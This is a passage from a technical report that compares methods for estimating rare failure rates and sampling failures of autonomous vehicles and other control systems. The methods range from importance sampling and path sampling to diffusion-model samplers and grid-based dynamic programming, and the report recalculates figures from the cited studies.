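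Starting values also strongly affected the value-based algorithm. Corso and colleagues first trained its network to output 0.1 in every state. Equal values make the sampler reproduce the disturbance model, so the first weights are close to 1, even though 0.1 is about 4,000 times too high for a run that starts upright. Without this step, the errors with five torques were 0.66 to 0.80 instead of 0.35 to 0.43.

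Both algorithms failed in early experiments with high-dimensional disturbances, which consist of many numbers at each step. Corso and colleagues give no figures, but they point out that a simple bell curve poorly approximates a complicated high-dimensional distribution. Errors also have more chances to build up. The pendulum has 20 random numbers, one for each step. A scene with five random numbers per step and 100 steps has 500, and a 5% error in the same direction for each would change the weight by a factor of $4 \times 10^{10}$.

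### State-dependent proposals

In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues studied longer runs and larger disturbances. They still used a network that outputs a bell curve for each state and trained it to match the failure distribution, but they changed how the training data are chosen.

The 2022 algorithm multiplies each failure by its weight, so a single rollout with a huge weight can dominate an update. Delecki and colleagues instead keep a fixed number of rollouts and train the network on all of them equally. In each round, they generate a new rollout to compete with each stored one. The new one takes its place with probability

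$$\min\left(1, \frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}}}\right).$$

A rollout has a high weight when the current proposal produces it less often than it should. Such a rollout tends to stay in the set for many rounds, and the network keeps training on it until the network can produce similar rollouts more easily.

At the start there are usually no failures to store, so the method replaces the sharp cutoff between failure and safety with a steep curve that makes near misses count a little. The curve affects only the training. The final estimate counts real failures with their ordinary importance weights, so the curve does not bias it.

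They tested the method on four systems:

| System (2024) | Failure probability | State variables | Random numbers per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Pedestrian crossing | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | 5 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | 12 | 1 | 40 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13 | 6 | 200 |

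At the crossing, the intelligent driver model drives a car towards a pedestrian. The disturbances change the pedestrian's acceleration and the position and speed that the car perceives. In the collision avoidance test, a system advises a pilot to climb or descend while the disturbances change another aircraft's vertical speed. The F-16 starts at 578 feet, diving and banked. Its safety system has to level the wings and pull up while sensor errors distort its measured orientation and rotation.

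Each method again had 50,000 rollouts in each of ten trials. The table gives the average size of the error relative to the true rate, which Delecki and colleagues estimated from 10 million Monte Carlo rollouts.

| Method (2024) | Pendulum | Pedestrian crossing | Collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.13 |
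| Policy gradient (2022 algorithm) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| State-dependent proposal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The new method had the smallest error on all four systems. The clearest improvement was on the F-16, which has 1,200 random numbers per run. The older policy-gradient algorithm did worse than Monte Carlo testing on three of the four, and on collision avoidance and the F-16 its estimates were on average 91% too low. So importance sampling with a poor proposal can be worse than no importance sampling. The gain over the cross-entropy method on collision avoidance is less certain, because both methods' errors varied a lot between trials.

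The pendulum comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The new method has an error of 0.06, compared with 0.47 for the 2022 algorithm, but that algorithm had already achieved 0.10 on the same problem with two proposals. Delecki and colleagues don't say which version they used, but it was probably the one with a single proposal, because its earlier error was close to 0.47.

The result shows that a single bell curve can cover both ways of falling if it depends on the state. The trained proposal pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. Near the upright position, the proposal doesn't need to favor either direction, because ordinary noise will start a lean one way or the other. The 2022 algorithm with one proposal also had access to the state but found only one way of falling, which suggests that the problem was its training, not the shape of its proposal.

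The samples also showed how the systems fail. In the F-16 test, the method learned to increase the error in the measured bank angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the pull-up. In the collision avoidance test, it produced collisions with the other aircraft coming from above and from below, while the cross-entropy method produced mostly collisions from below.

### Estimating the logarithm of the rate

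In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop, May 2025), Lipkis and Agogino estimate the logarithm of the failure rate without importance sampling. They first use adaptive stress testing to find a likely failure, then start a Markov chain from it so that the chain doesn't have to search for one.

A chain that visits only failures cannot reveal how rare failures are. Lipkis and Agogino therefore use path sampling, which connects ordinary runs to failing runs through a series of intermediate distributions:

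$$q_\theta(\tau) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,d(\tau)}{\ln\theta}\right) p(\tau), \qquad 0 < \theta < 1.$$

Here $d(\tau)$ is the closest that a run came to failure, with 0 for an actual failure, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. When $\theta$ is near 0, the exponential factor is close to 1, and $q_\theta$ is almost the same as the disturbance model. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the factor shrinks towards 0 for every run that doesn't fail. The total probability under $q_\theta$ thus falls from 1 to the failure rate $m$. Adding up the changes in its logarithm gives

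$$\ln m = -\int_0^1 \frac{\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\theta[d(\tau)]}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}\,d\theta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over runs drawn from $q_\theta$. The tester therefore needs only the average miss distance at many values of $\theta$, and each of these averages is easy to measure even when failures are extremely rare. The paper's introduction describes the learned policy as the bridge between the distributions, but in the estimation algorithm it only supplies the starting run. The softened failure condition does the bridging.

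One test of the estimate used a drone whose altitude changes at random in each of five steps, and which fails if it drops more than 15 metres. The exact failure probability is $9.85 \times 10^{-12}$, which has a natural logarithm of −25.343. After about 10 million simulated runs, the estimate of this logarithm was −25.480, with a standard error of 0.575. This corresponds to a probability of $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, with a 95% interval that extends about a factor of three in each direction. Monte Carlo testing would need around $3 \times 10^{11}$ runs for similar precision (this report's calculation).

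Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high by an average of about 0.7 standard errors, and this bias is unexplained. Overestimating the failure rate is the more cautious error in a safety test, and the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, but Lipkis and Agogino have not proved how large it is.

The other example shows the kind of bug such a search can find. A drone has to hover inside a square, but a sign error in its controller creates diagonal strips where the controller makes no corrections. Ten million Monte Carlo runs would not reveal the bug, while the learned policy quickly steered the drone out of the square along the strips. This example has no known failure rate, so it tests the search and the sampling but not the accuracy of the estimate.

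### Upper bounds that allow for missed failures

None of these methods guarantees that the sampler has found every important failure mode. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves how misleading the result can be when the sampler misses one. In its example, a system fails if a single disturbance, drawn from a standard bell curve, is very large in either direction. The tester samples from a bell curve centered at the edge of the failure region on one side.

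Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −4, and the tester centres the sampler on 4. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but the sampler draws a value below −4 with a probability of only about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, so in practice the tester sees only failures above 4. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is about half the true rate, and its apparent relative error is about 2% (calculated here). The pendulum estimate with one proposal went wrong in almost exactly this way.

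A missed mode isn't always important. If the system fails beyond 4 or below −6, the negative side accounts for only about 0.003% of the failure probability, so an estimate that misses it is still nearly right. But its theoretical variance is about 6 billion times that of Monte Carlo testing, because of failures that the tester will never see. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore regard criteria based on variance as too strict in *Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. However, a tester who has missed a mode usually doesn't know whether its share of the failure probability is large or small.

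Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. Their method first collects safe and failing runs with any available sampler. It assumes that failures are monotone: if a disturbance sequence causes a failure, so does any sequence that is at least as extreme at every step. A safe run therefore implies that every sequence that is no more extreme at any step is also safe. The method treats all sequences that it can't show to be safe in this way as failures.

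In the braking example, suppose the tester has seen that braking only at step 1 or only at step 2 is safe, but hasn't tried braking only at step 3. The safe runs also show that not braking is safe. Every other sequence counts as a crash, including the untested one, so the bound is $0.028 + 0.081 = 0.109$. This is about four times too high, but it can't be too low. Testing the missing sequence would lower the bound to 0.028. Gaps in the tester's knowledge therefore raise this estimate, while an ordinary estimate comes out too low when the proposal policy has gaps.

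With continuous disturbances, the edge of the proven safe region is very jagged. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then shift that boundary until it lies entirely inside the safe region. An optimisation program finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged failure region, and importance sampling uses a mixture of bell curves centred on those points. The result comes with a guarantee: for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ and risk $\delta$,

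$$P\big(\hat m < (1-\varepsilon)\,m\big) \leq \delta,$$

and the number of samples needed grows only slowly as failures become rarer. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can be above the true rate. That depends on how well the first set of runs and the network describe the boundary.

One test of the method used a car that follows another vehicle for 60 seconds using the intelligent driver model. The driver ahead changes acceleration at random every 4 seconds, which gives 15 random numbers per run. Monte Carlo testing found no crashes in 10,000 samples. A cross-entropy sampler with a single bell curve gave stable estimates, but they were lower than those from a mixture of 64 bell curves, which suggests that the simpler sampler missed some crashes. Smoothing the jagged boundary reduced the number of sampling centres needed from 5,644 to 42. The true crash rate is unknown, so we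 can't tell from this test how close the upper bound came to it. On a simpler random-walk problem, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true rate.

The guarantee fails if failures are not monotone. The following car described earlier stays alert for one step after the car ahead brakes, so it crashes if the car ahead brakes at steps 1 and 3 but not if it brakes at all three steps. A tester who assumes monotonicity and sees no crash after three brakings would conclude that every milder sequence is safe, and would certify a failure rate of 0 when the true rate is 0.009.

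Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of disturbances to check whether their car-following problem was monotone, and it appeared to be. The left turn across traffic almost certainly isn't monotone. If the other car speeds up a little, it may hit the turning car, but if it speeds up a lot, it may clear the junction before the turning car gets there.

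## Comparison with methods that learn from complete rollouts

A tester who computes failure probabilities on a grid has to place the vehicles in a chosen state, simulate one step, and repeat this millions of times. But many simulators can only run a scene from start to finish. Several methods can generate many failures from complete rollouts alone, though it is harder to tell whether these failures occur in the right proportions.

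### Cross-entropy search on a simulated highway

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving programs on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles. Each rollout began with a random draw of about 500 numbers, which set the vehicles' positions, directions and speeds, and 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other vehicles. The tester did not intervene during the rollout. The cross-entropy method therefore needed only those numbers and one score per rollout, the shortest time to collision.

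The learned sampler placed the other vehicles so that they boxed in the tested car, and it made the vehicles behind that car 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues allowed only small changes to the network's weights, because larger changes would have made the driving less human and because importance weights become numerically unstable with so many random numbers.

The comparison with Monte Carlo testing doesn't count the rollouts used for learning. For the first program, which used lidar, the method ran 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts before the 100,000 that produced the estimate, for a total of 600,000. At the strictest threshold, the estimate's standard error was 8.9 per million. Judging by the largest Monte Carlo test, 600,000 ordinary rollouts would have given a standard error of about 4.6 per million (calculated here), so the method was less precise than Monte Carlo testing for the same amount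 of simulation.

The result for the second program, which used a camera, was better. Simulations with camera images ran about 15 times slower, so O'Kelly and colleagues limited learning to 20,000 rollouts. With another 50,000 rollouts for the estimate, the standard error was 1.8 per 100,000, compared with roughly 3 to 4 for Monte Carlo testing with the same total number of rollouts. But at one of the looser thresholds, the estimated rate was 19 per 100,000, while Monte Carlo testing gave 43. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors (also calculated here). A sampler that misses some dangerous situations would underestimate the rate in this way.

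### Approaching failure in stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to guess the shape of the distribution of dangerous situations. The tester runs a batch of rollouts, discards the safest, and replaces them with copies of the others. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies, but each changed rollout must remain at least as dangerous as the current level requires. Each round uses a stricter level than the last. The failure probability is the product of the shares of rollouts that reach each level. If one in ten reaches each of six successive levels, the product is $10^{-6}$, and none of the six shares is hard to measure.

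In 2019, Norden and colleagues applied this method to OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system. The car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision in about one in 10,000 ten-second rollouts, or once every 1,250 miles. Monte Carlo testing was more efficient than splitting for events more common than about one in a thousand, but splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events.

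They also trained a neural network on the dangerous rollouts and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold, and this comparison does include the rollouts used for splitting. The failures fell into four groups, separated by weather and by the difference in speed between the vehicles. Failures in rain had twice the median probability of failures in direct sunlight. Engineers need this sort of comparison to decide what to fix first.

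Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with the kind of gradual penalty that Lipkis and Agogino later used in path sampling. If $x$ is the full set of disturbances in a run, $f(x)$ its safety score and $\gamma$ the score at which a run counts as a failure, stage $k$ uses the distribution proportional to

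$$\rho_k(x) = p(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\, f(x)-\gamma)\big).$$

A run that misses failure by 2 units keeps 14% of its probability when $\beta = 1$ and 0.005% when $\beta = 5$. The tester raises $\beta$ from 0 in stages, estimates the fraction of total probability that remains after each stage, and multiplies these fractions.

The gradual penalty has a slope, unlike a hard level, so the sampler can use gradients, which measure how much the safety score changes when each disturbance changes slightly. The sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats a set of disturbances like a ball on a hilly surface. It gives the ball a random push and follows the slope, which moves the ball much further than small random changes would.

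The estimate at each stage is accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap. Adding stages increases the overlap but needs more simulation. Sinha and colleagues instead increased the overlap by training neural networks to transform each distribution into nearly the same bell curve.

### Gradients through the simulator

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) used the same sampling method to collect failures, but without the stages. They wrote the simulator and the policy under test so that software could calculate exact gradients through a whole rollout. They also replaced the sharp boundary between failure and safety with a narrow bell curve in the distance to failure.

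| System (2023) | Failures, Monte Carlo testing | Failures, gradient-based sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 0.3% | 98% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 0.05% | 78% |
| Lunar lander | 0.003% | 16% |

The paper also reports 2 to 9 times as many failures per second as Monte Carlo testing. By this report's calculation, the failure rates and running times in the same results imply roughly 30 to 190 times as many, so the speed figures are hard to interpret.

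The method doesn't need the Markov property, because it works on the disturbances of a whole run. The lunar lander, for example, acts on an estimate of its motion that it updates from noisy measurements. In the most likely failure, a measurement error late in the descent makes the lander seem higher than it is, so it doesn't increase thrust in time.

A chain of samples seldom crosses from one failure mode to another, so Delecki and colleagues ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. This finds more modes, but the number of samples in each mode depends partly on how many chains began near it. The pendulum results suggest that this happened. Falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, and falls in the other −28.1. The overall average was −24.7, so about two-thirds of the sampled falls were in the less likely direction. Monte Carlo testing had an overall average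 of −18.4, which would put that share at about a tenth if its averages for each direction were the same as those of the chains (calculated here).

### Diffusion models and their retraining loop

A diffusion model can represent several failure modes at once. Here, its training examples are sequences of disturbances that lead to a crash. The tester adds random noise to each sequence in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo each step. The network can then turn pure noise into new sequences of this kind.

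Such examples are scarce at first, so the tester uses the model to generate more. The tester starts with ordinary rollouts and scores each by how close it came to a crash. It trains the model on the most dangerous ones, uses the model to generate sequences meant to come even closer, simulates these, and retrains the model on the most dangerous of all the sequences so far. The tester repeats the last three steps until the cutoff for "most dangerous" reaches an actual crash or stops improving.

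*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) tested this approach on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. Its samples matched the failure distribution better than those of the other methods tested. On a toy problem, training took half as many rounds when the network also received each example's distance to failure.

The loop preserves the proportions among failures as long as the model learns each round's distribution perfectly. It selects runs only by their distance from a crash, and every crash has a distance of 0, so selection doesn't favour one crash over another. But the version described below uses no importance weights in training, so a failure mode that becomes too rare in one round tends to stay too rare in the next.

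*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to varying starting conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can also produce failures from a chosen start, but often needs a lot of data or many simulation runs. One of their examples is the dense reinforcement learning method of Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023), which trains an adversary to cause collisions.

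The test scenario was a four-way junction. The intelligent driver model controls a car that arrives from the south, and a second car arrives from any of the four roads. The disturbances are errors in the second car's measured position and speed at 23 time steps. For comparison, about 771 million Monte Carlo rollouts, run over three weeks, produced at least 1,000 crashes for each road. Coverage in the table is, roughly, the share of those crashes that have a generated crash close by.

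| Second car's road (2025) | Failure rate, Monte Carlo testing | Crashes, diffusion | Crashes, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00000145 | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 0.0000217 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0000925 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.000757 | 0.48% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The result for the south is notable because ordinary rollouts there crash only about once in 690,000 runs. Training used few rollouts, about 1,500 to 8,000 for each of the four models at 256 per round (calculated here), but it took 16 to 90 hours on an older graphics card. The crash rates for the other three roads are low partly because the simulator also chooses the second car's behaviour and the first car's destination at random, so no choice of sensor errors can guarantee a crash.

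A follow-up study by the same group, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, reports that a single model for all four roads didn't work because crashes with cars from the north quickly dominated the training data, and the model overlooked failure modes from the other roads. The researchers therefore trained a separate model for each road.

Some dominance by one road is correct. If the second car is equally likely to come from each road, the Monte Carlo rates imply that 87% of all crashes involve a car from the north, 11% one from the east, 2.5% one from the west and 0.2% one from the south (calculated here). A sample of 100 crashes from the true distribution would probably include none from the south. Separate models for each road let an engineer study them all, but combining their crashes in the right proportions requires each road's failure rate.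 Here those rates came from three weeks of Monte Carlo testing, which the sampler was meant to replace.

### What each method needs

| Method | Start from any state | Disturbance probabilities | Gradients | Near-miss score | Simulation in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming on a grid | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5.67 million single steps for two cars |
| Cross-entropy method | No | Yes | No | Yes | 70,000 and 600,000 rollouts |
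| Multilevel splitting | No | Yes | No | Yes | 450 rollouts to start, more at each level |
| Neural bridge sampling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several rollouts per sample at each stage |
| Gradient-based sampling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10,000 to 30,000 samples |
| Diffusion model | No | Random draws are enough | No | Yes | About 1,500 to 8,000 rollouts for training |
| Adaptive stress testing | No | Yes | No | Usually | Several thousand rollouts, including tuning |

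Dynamic programming is the most demanding method in the first column and the least demanding in the fourth. It starts from crashes, so the tester doesn't have to define what counts as a near miss. The rollout methods depend heavily on that definition. If a sign error in the driving software causes a crash with no near misses around it, a score based on distance can't guide these methods toward it.

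Gradients are the hardest requirement for a company to meet, because computing them normally takes differentiable versions of the simulator and the driving software. Sinha and colleagues note that a tester can instead fit an approximate model and differentiate it.

The diffusion loop has an advantage when the disturbance model is a neural network trained on traffic. Such a network may produce realistic behaviour without providing a way to calculate its probability. The loop can still use this behaviour, but calculating importance weights requires the probability.

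### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of Torc Robotics, a company that develops self-driving trucks. In the simulated scene, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane on a highway. The disturbances are errors in that vehicle's perceived position at each time step.

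The error sizes in the study come from what a sensor specification might allow, not from measurements. The standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, so it is 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A sensor that meets the specification should cause no more crashes than occur in the test. This avoids having to measure real sensor errors, but the study's probabilities don't describe how often events happen on the road.

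| Method (July 2026) | Training runs | Test runs | Crashes in test | Average log-probability of a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | – | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

When the intelligent driver model controlled the car instead, 40.1% of Monte Carlo runs ended in a crash. The same model drove the tested car in the 2020 left-turn experiments and in both 2025 junction studies, so those methods were tested on a much weaker driver.

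Zero crashes in 2,000 Monte Carlo runs shows only that the planner's failure rate in this scene is probably below 0.15% (calculated here). Warner and colleagues contrast those 2,000 runs with the 300 that each of the other methods needed, but the 300 leaves out training. It also leaves out the tuning of adaptive stress testing, which took another 4,500 runs (15 configurations with 300 runs each). The diffusion model still used fewer runs in total (1,300) than Monte Carlo testing, and it produced about 33 crashes.

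Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely crash, but the crashes it found were far less likely than those from the diffusion model. If crashes take about the same number of time steps with both methods, the difference in log-probability means that a typical crash from adaptive stress testing is less probable by a factor of about $10^{600}$. Its crashes were also more severe, with an average squared impact speed of 165, compared with 115 for the diffusion model.

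The crashes also resembled each other. Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a data set, to 300 of them. The sideways errors followed one consistent pattern, and the errors along the road fell into three groups. A crash requires the other vehicle to appear too far left, but the adversary first shifted its apparent position to the right, with no benefit. This suggests that the search had settled on a recurring pattern rather than the most likely crash.

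The patterns are still useful. Warner and colleagues turned each group back into a typical sequence of errors, and these sequences caused crashes in every scene they tried. An engineer could replay such sequences after every software update. The trained adversary also caused a crash in all 200 runs when they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away.

The diffusion model's 300 test runs contained nine crashes and ten near misses. In four of the crashes, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid a collision, so Warner and colleagues classify only the other five as planner failures. They describe the diffusion model's crashes as more diverse, but the sample is small and they ran the pattern analysis only on the crashes from adaptive stress testing.

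### Why more crashes can mean a worse sample

Adaptive stress testing is about 30 times better in the truck results when measured by crashes per run, but this measure ignores how well a sampler covers the failure distribution. A sampler can reach 100% by repeating a single crash. In the braking example with a starting gap of 2, if a sampler always makes the car ahead brake twice immediately, it crashes every time but misses 64% of the failure probability. Monte Carlo testing crashes in only 2.8% of rollouts, but it samples crashes in exact proportion to their probability.

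The crash rate can also depend more on the sampler's settings than on the software under test. In the tuning runs for the truck, adaptive stress testing crashed the same planner in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the settings. The two settings with a 3% crash rate produced the most probable crashes, with average log-probabilities of −1,186 and −1,885.

The second junction study gives a cleaner comparison because Monte Carlo crashes were available as a reference. The diffusion model needs 1,000 denoising steps to generate a sequence, so *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* trained a second network to do the same in one step. This reduced the time for 1,000 sequences from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For cars from the north, the share of sequences that ended in a crash rose from 0.48% to 2.3% because the faster network concentrated on fewer kinds of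 crash, which lowered coverage from 0.90 to 0.20.

Exact values of $v(s)$ avoid this trade-off, since every rollout crashes and the crashes occur in the right proportions. Approximate samplers face the trade-off, and importance weights can correct the proportions only if the tester can calculate how likely the sampler was to produce each crash. This is difficult for a diffusion model because it can reach the same final sequence through countless series of intermediate noisy sequences, and the calculation has to sum over all of them. The truck study therefore gives no estimate of the planner's failure rate from either method.

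### The cost of one backward pass

Corso and colleagues (2020) compared samplers by crashes per rollout and didn't count the simulation needed to fill the grid. Filling the two-car grid takes 5.67 million single-step simulations, which is as many steps as about 142,000 Monte Carlo rollouts of 40 steps (7.2 seconds) each.

At the measured failure rate of 0.008, those rollouts would contain about 1,100 crashes, enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 3%. The crashes would also follow the failure distribution without any correction. In this scene, Monte Carlo testing would therefore have estimated the distribution better with the same amount of simulation.

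The grid becomes worthwhile only if the tester wants many more crashes. Its sampler crashes in one rollout out of six but tries seven disturbances at every step, so each crash takes as much computation as 42 ordinary rollouts. Monte Carlo testing needs 125 rollouts per crash. The grid therefore saves the equivalent of 83 rollouts per crash, which makes up for the computation needed to build it after about 1,700 crashes.

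Rarer failures change the result completely. The table assumes that one in six of the sampler's rollouts still ends in a crash, which is optimistic because grid errors may do more harm when failures are rarer.

| Failure rate | Monte Carlo crashes for the cost of the grid | Rollouts for 100 crashes, Monte Carlo testing | Rollouts for 100 crashes, grid and sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1,134 | 12,500 | 146,000 |
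| 0.0001 | 14 | 1 million | 146,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.14 | 100 million | 146,000 |

At one failure in a million, there is an 87% chance that 142,000 Monte Carlo rollouts would produce no crash at all. For 100 crashes, the two methods cost the same at a failure rate of about 0.0007. (All the figures in this cost comparison are calculated here, and they leave out the arithmetic of the sweeps.)

However, Monte Carlo testing is a weak baseline at these failure rates. The diffusion model for cars from the south trained on about 1,500 rollouts at a failure rate near one in a million, which is roughly a hundredth of the simulation that the two-car grid needs. This isn't a direct comparison, because the scenes and disturbances differ. Training the diffusion model also took 16 hours, whereas a simple simulator that runs a million steps per second would finish the grid's 5.67 million steps in about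 six seconds. Backward computation therefore suits fast simulators, while a diffusion model has the advantage when each run is slow.

With the grid, a tester can also store the next state for each grid point and disturbance, then recompute $v(s)$ for a hundred different disturbance models without another simulation step. The stored states remain valid because they depend on the simulator and the policy under test, but not on how probable each disturbance is. The amount of simulation per crash doesn't reflect this benefit. Reusing the states would be valuable in the left-turn scene, where the probabilities are set by hand. However, a new version of the policy can change every next state, so the tester has to simulate all 5.67 million steps again.

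Backward computation is therefore worthwhile when failures are rare, a few variables describe the whole scene, single steps take little compute, and the tester wants results for many starting conditions or disturbance models.

### Restarting a complete driving system

The driving systems that companies test contain far more software than a car-following formula and a junction rule, and they are much harder to restart in a chosen state. Norden and colleagues had to modify OpenPilot before they could repeat a run reliably, because its components exchange messages in no fixed order and rely on a real-time clock. They made the control components run one after another and replaced the real-time clock with the simulator's clock.

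Repeatable runs make replay possible, but dynamic programming also requires a state that includes everything the software stores from earlier steps. In one OpenPilot crash, sunlight blinded the camera, the system's estimate of the position of the car ahead became uncertain, and the planner accelerated into the car. A grid of positions and speeds can't represent that uncertainty.

The truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested in 2026 has separate modes for arrival, highway driving and departure, and selects paths over a long horizon. For a backward calculation, the tester would have to set the mode, and possibly the current path, at every grid point. Warner and colleagues avoided this by leaving the truck's software unmodified. They passed messages between it and the sampler, added an error to each observation, and recorded the outcome.

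Simulation time is a manageable obstacle. The truck simulator took about 47 seconds per run, so 142,000 runs would take 77 days on one machine or a day on a hundred. At the study's price of $1.20 an hour, they would cost about $2,200 (calculated here). But a grid with 900 combinations per vehicle would leave out most of what determines the planner's next action.

Some simulators can save a snapshot of a run and reload it. This helps with searches that branch from an earlier moment, but it can only restore situations that a run has already reached. A grid also requires states that no run has visited, each with a believable memory for the driving software.

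Simulators in which neural networks drive the other vehicles have a large state. In the 2018 highway test, 404 randomly drawn weights determined how the other vehicles drove throughout a rollout. The probability of a crash depends on those weights, so the state must include them along with the positions and speeds. If a network predicts the next moment from several earlier ones, the state must include those too. Waymo's 2024 work showed that simulations can start from recorded traffic, so the required restarts are feasible, but a compact state is harder to obtain. The motion planner test of 2026 described each scenario with 384 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each would have about $10^{115}$ points.

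A tester could still run dynamic programming on a simplified scene, with a basic driver model in place of the real software, and use the resulting values to choose disturbances in the full simulator. Importance weights would keep the estimated failure rate unbiased as long as the simplified values were never 0 where the real software could crash. None of these studies tried this. The simplified values might mostly favor disturbances that crash the basic model but not the real software, since in the truck results the intelligent driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs and the commercial planner in none.
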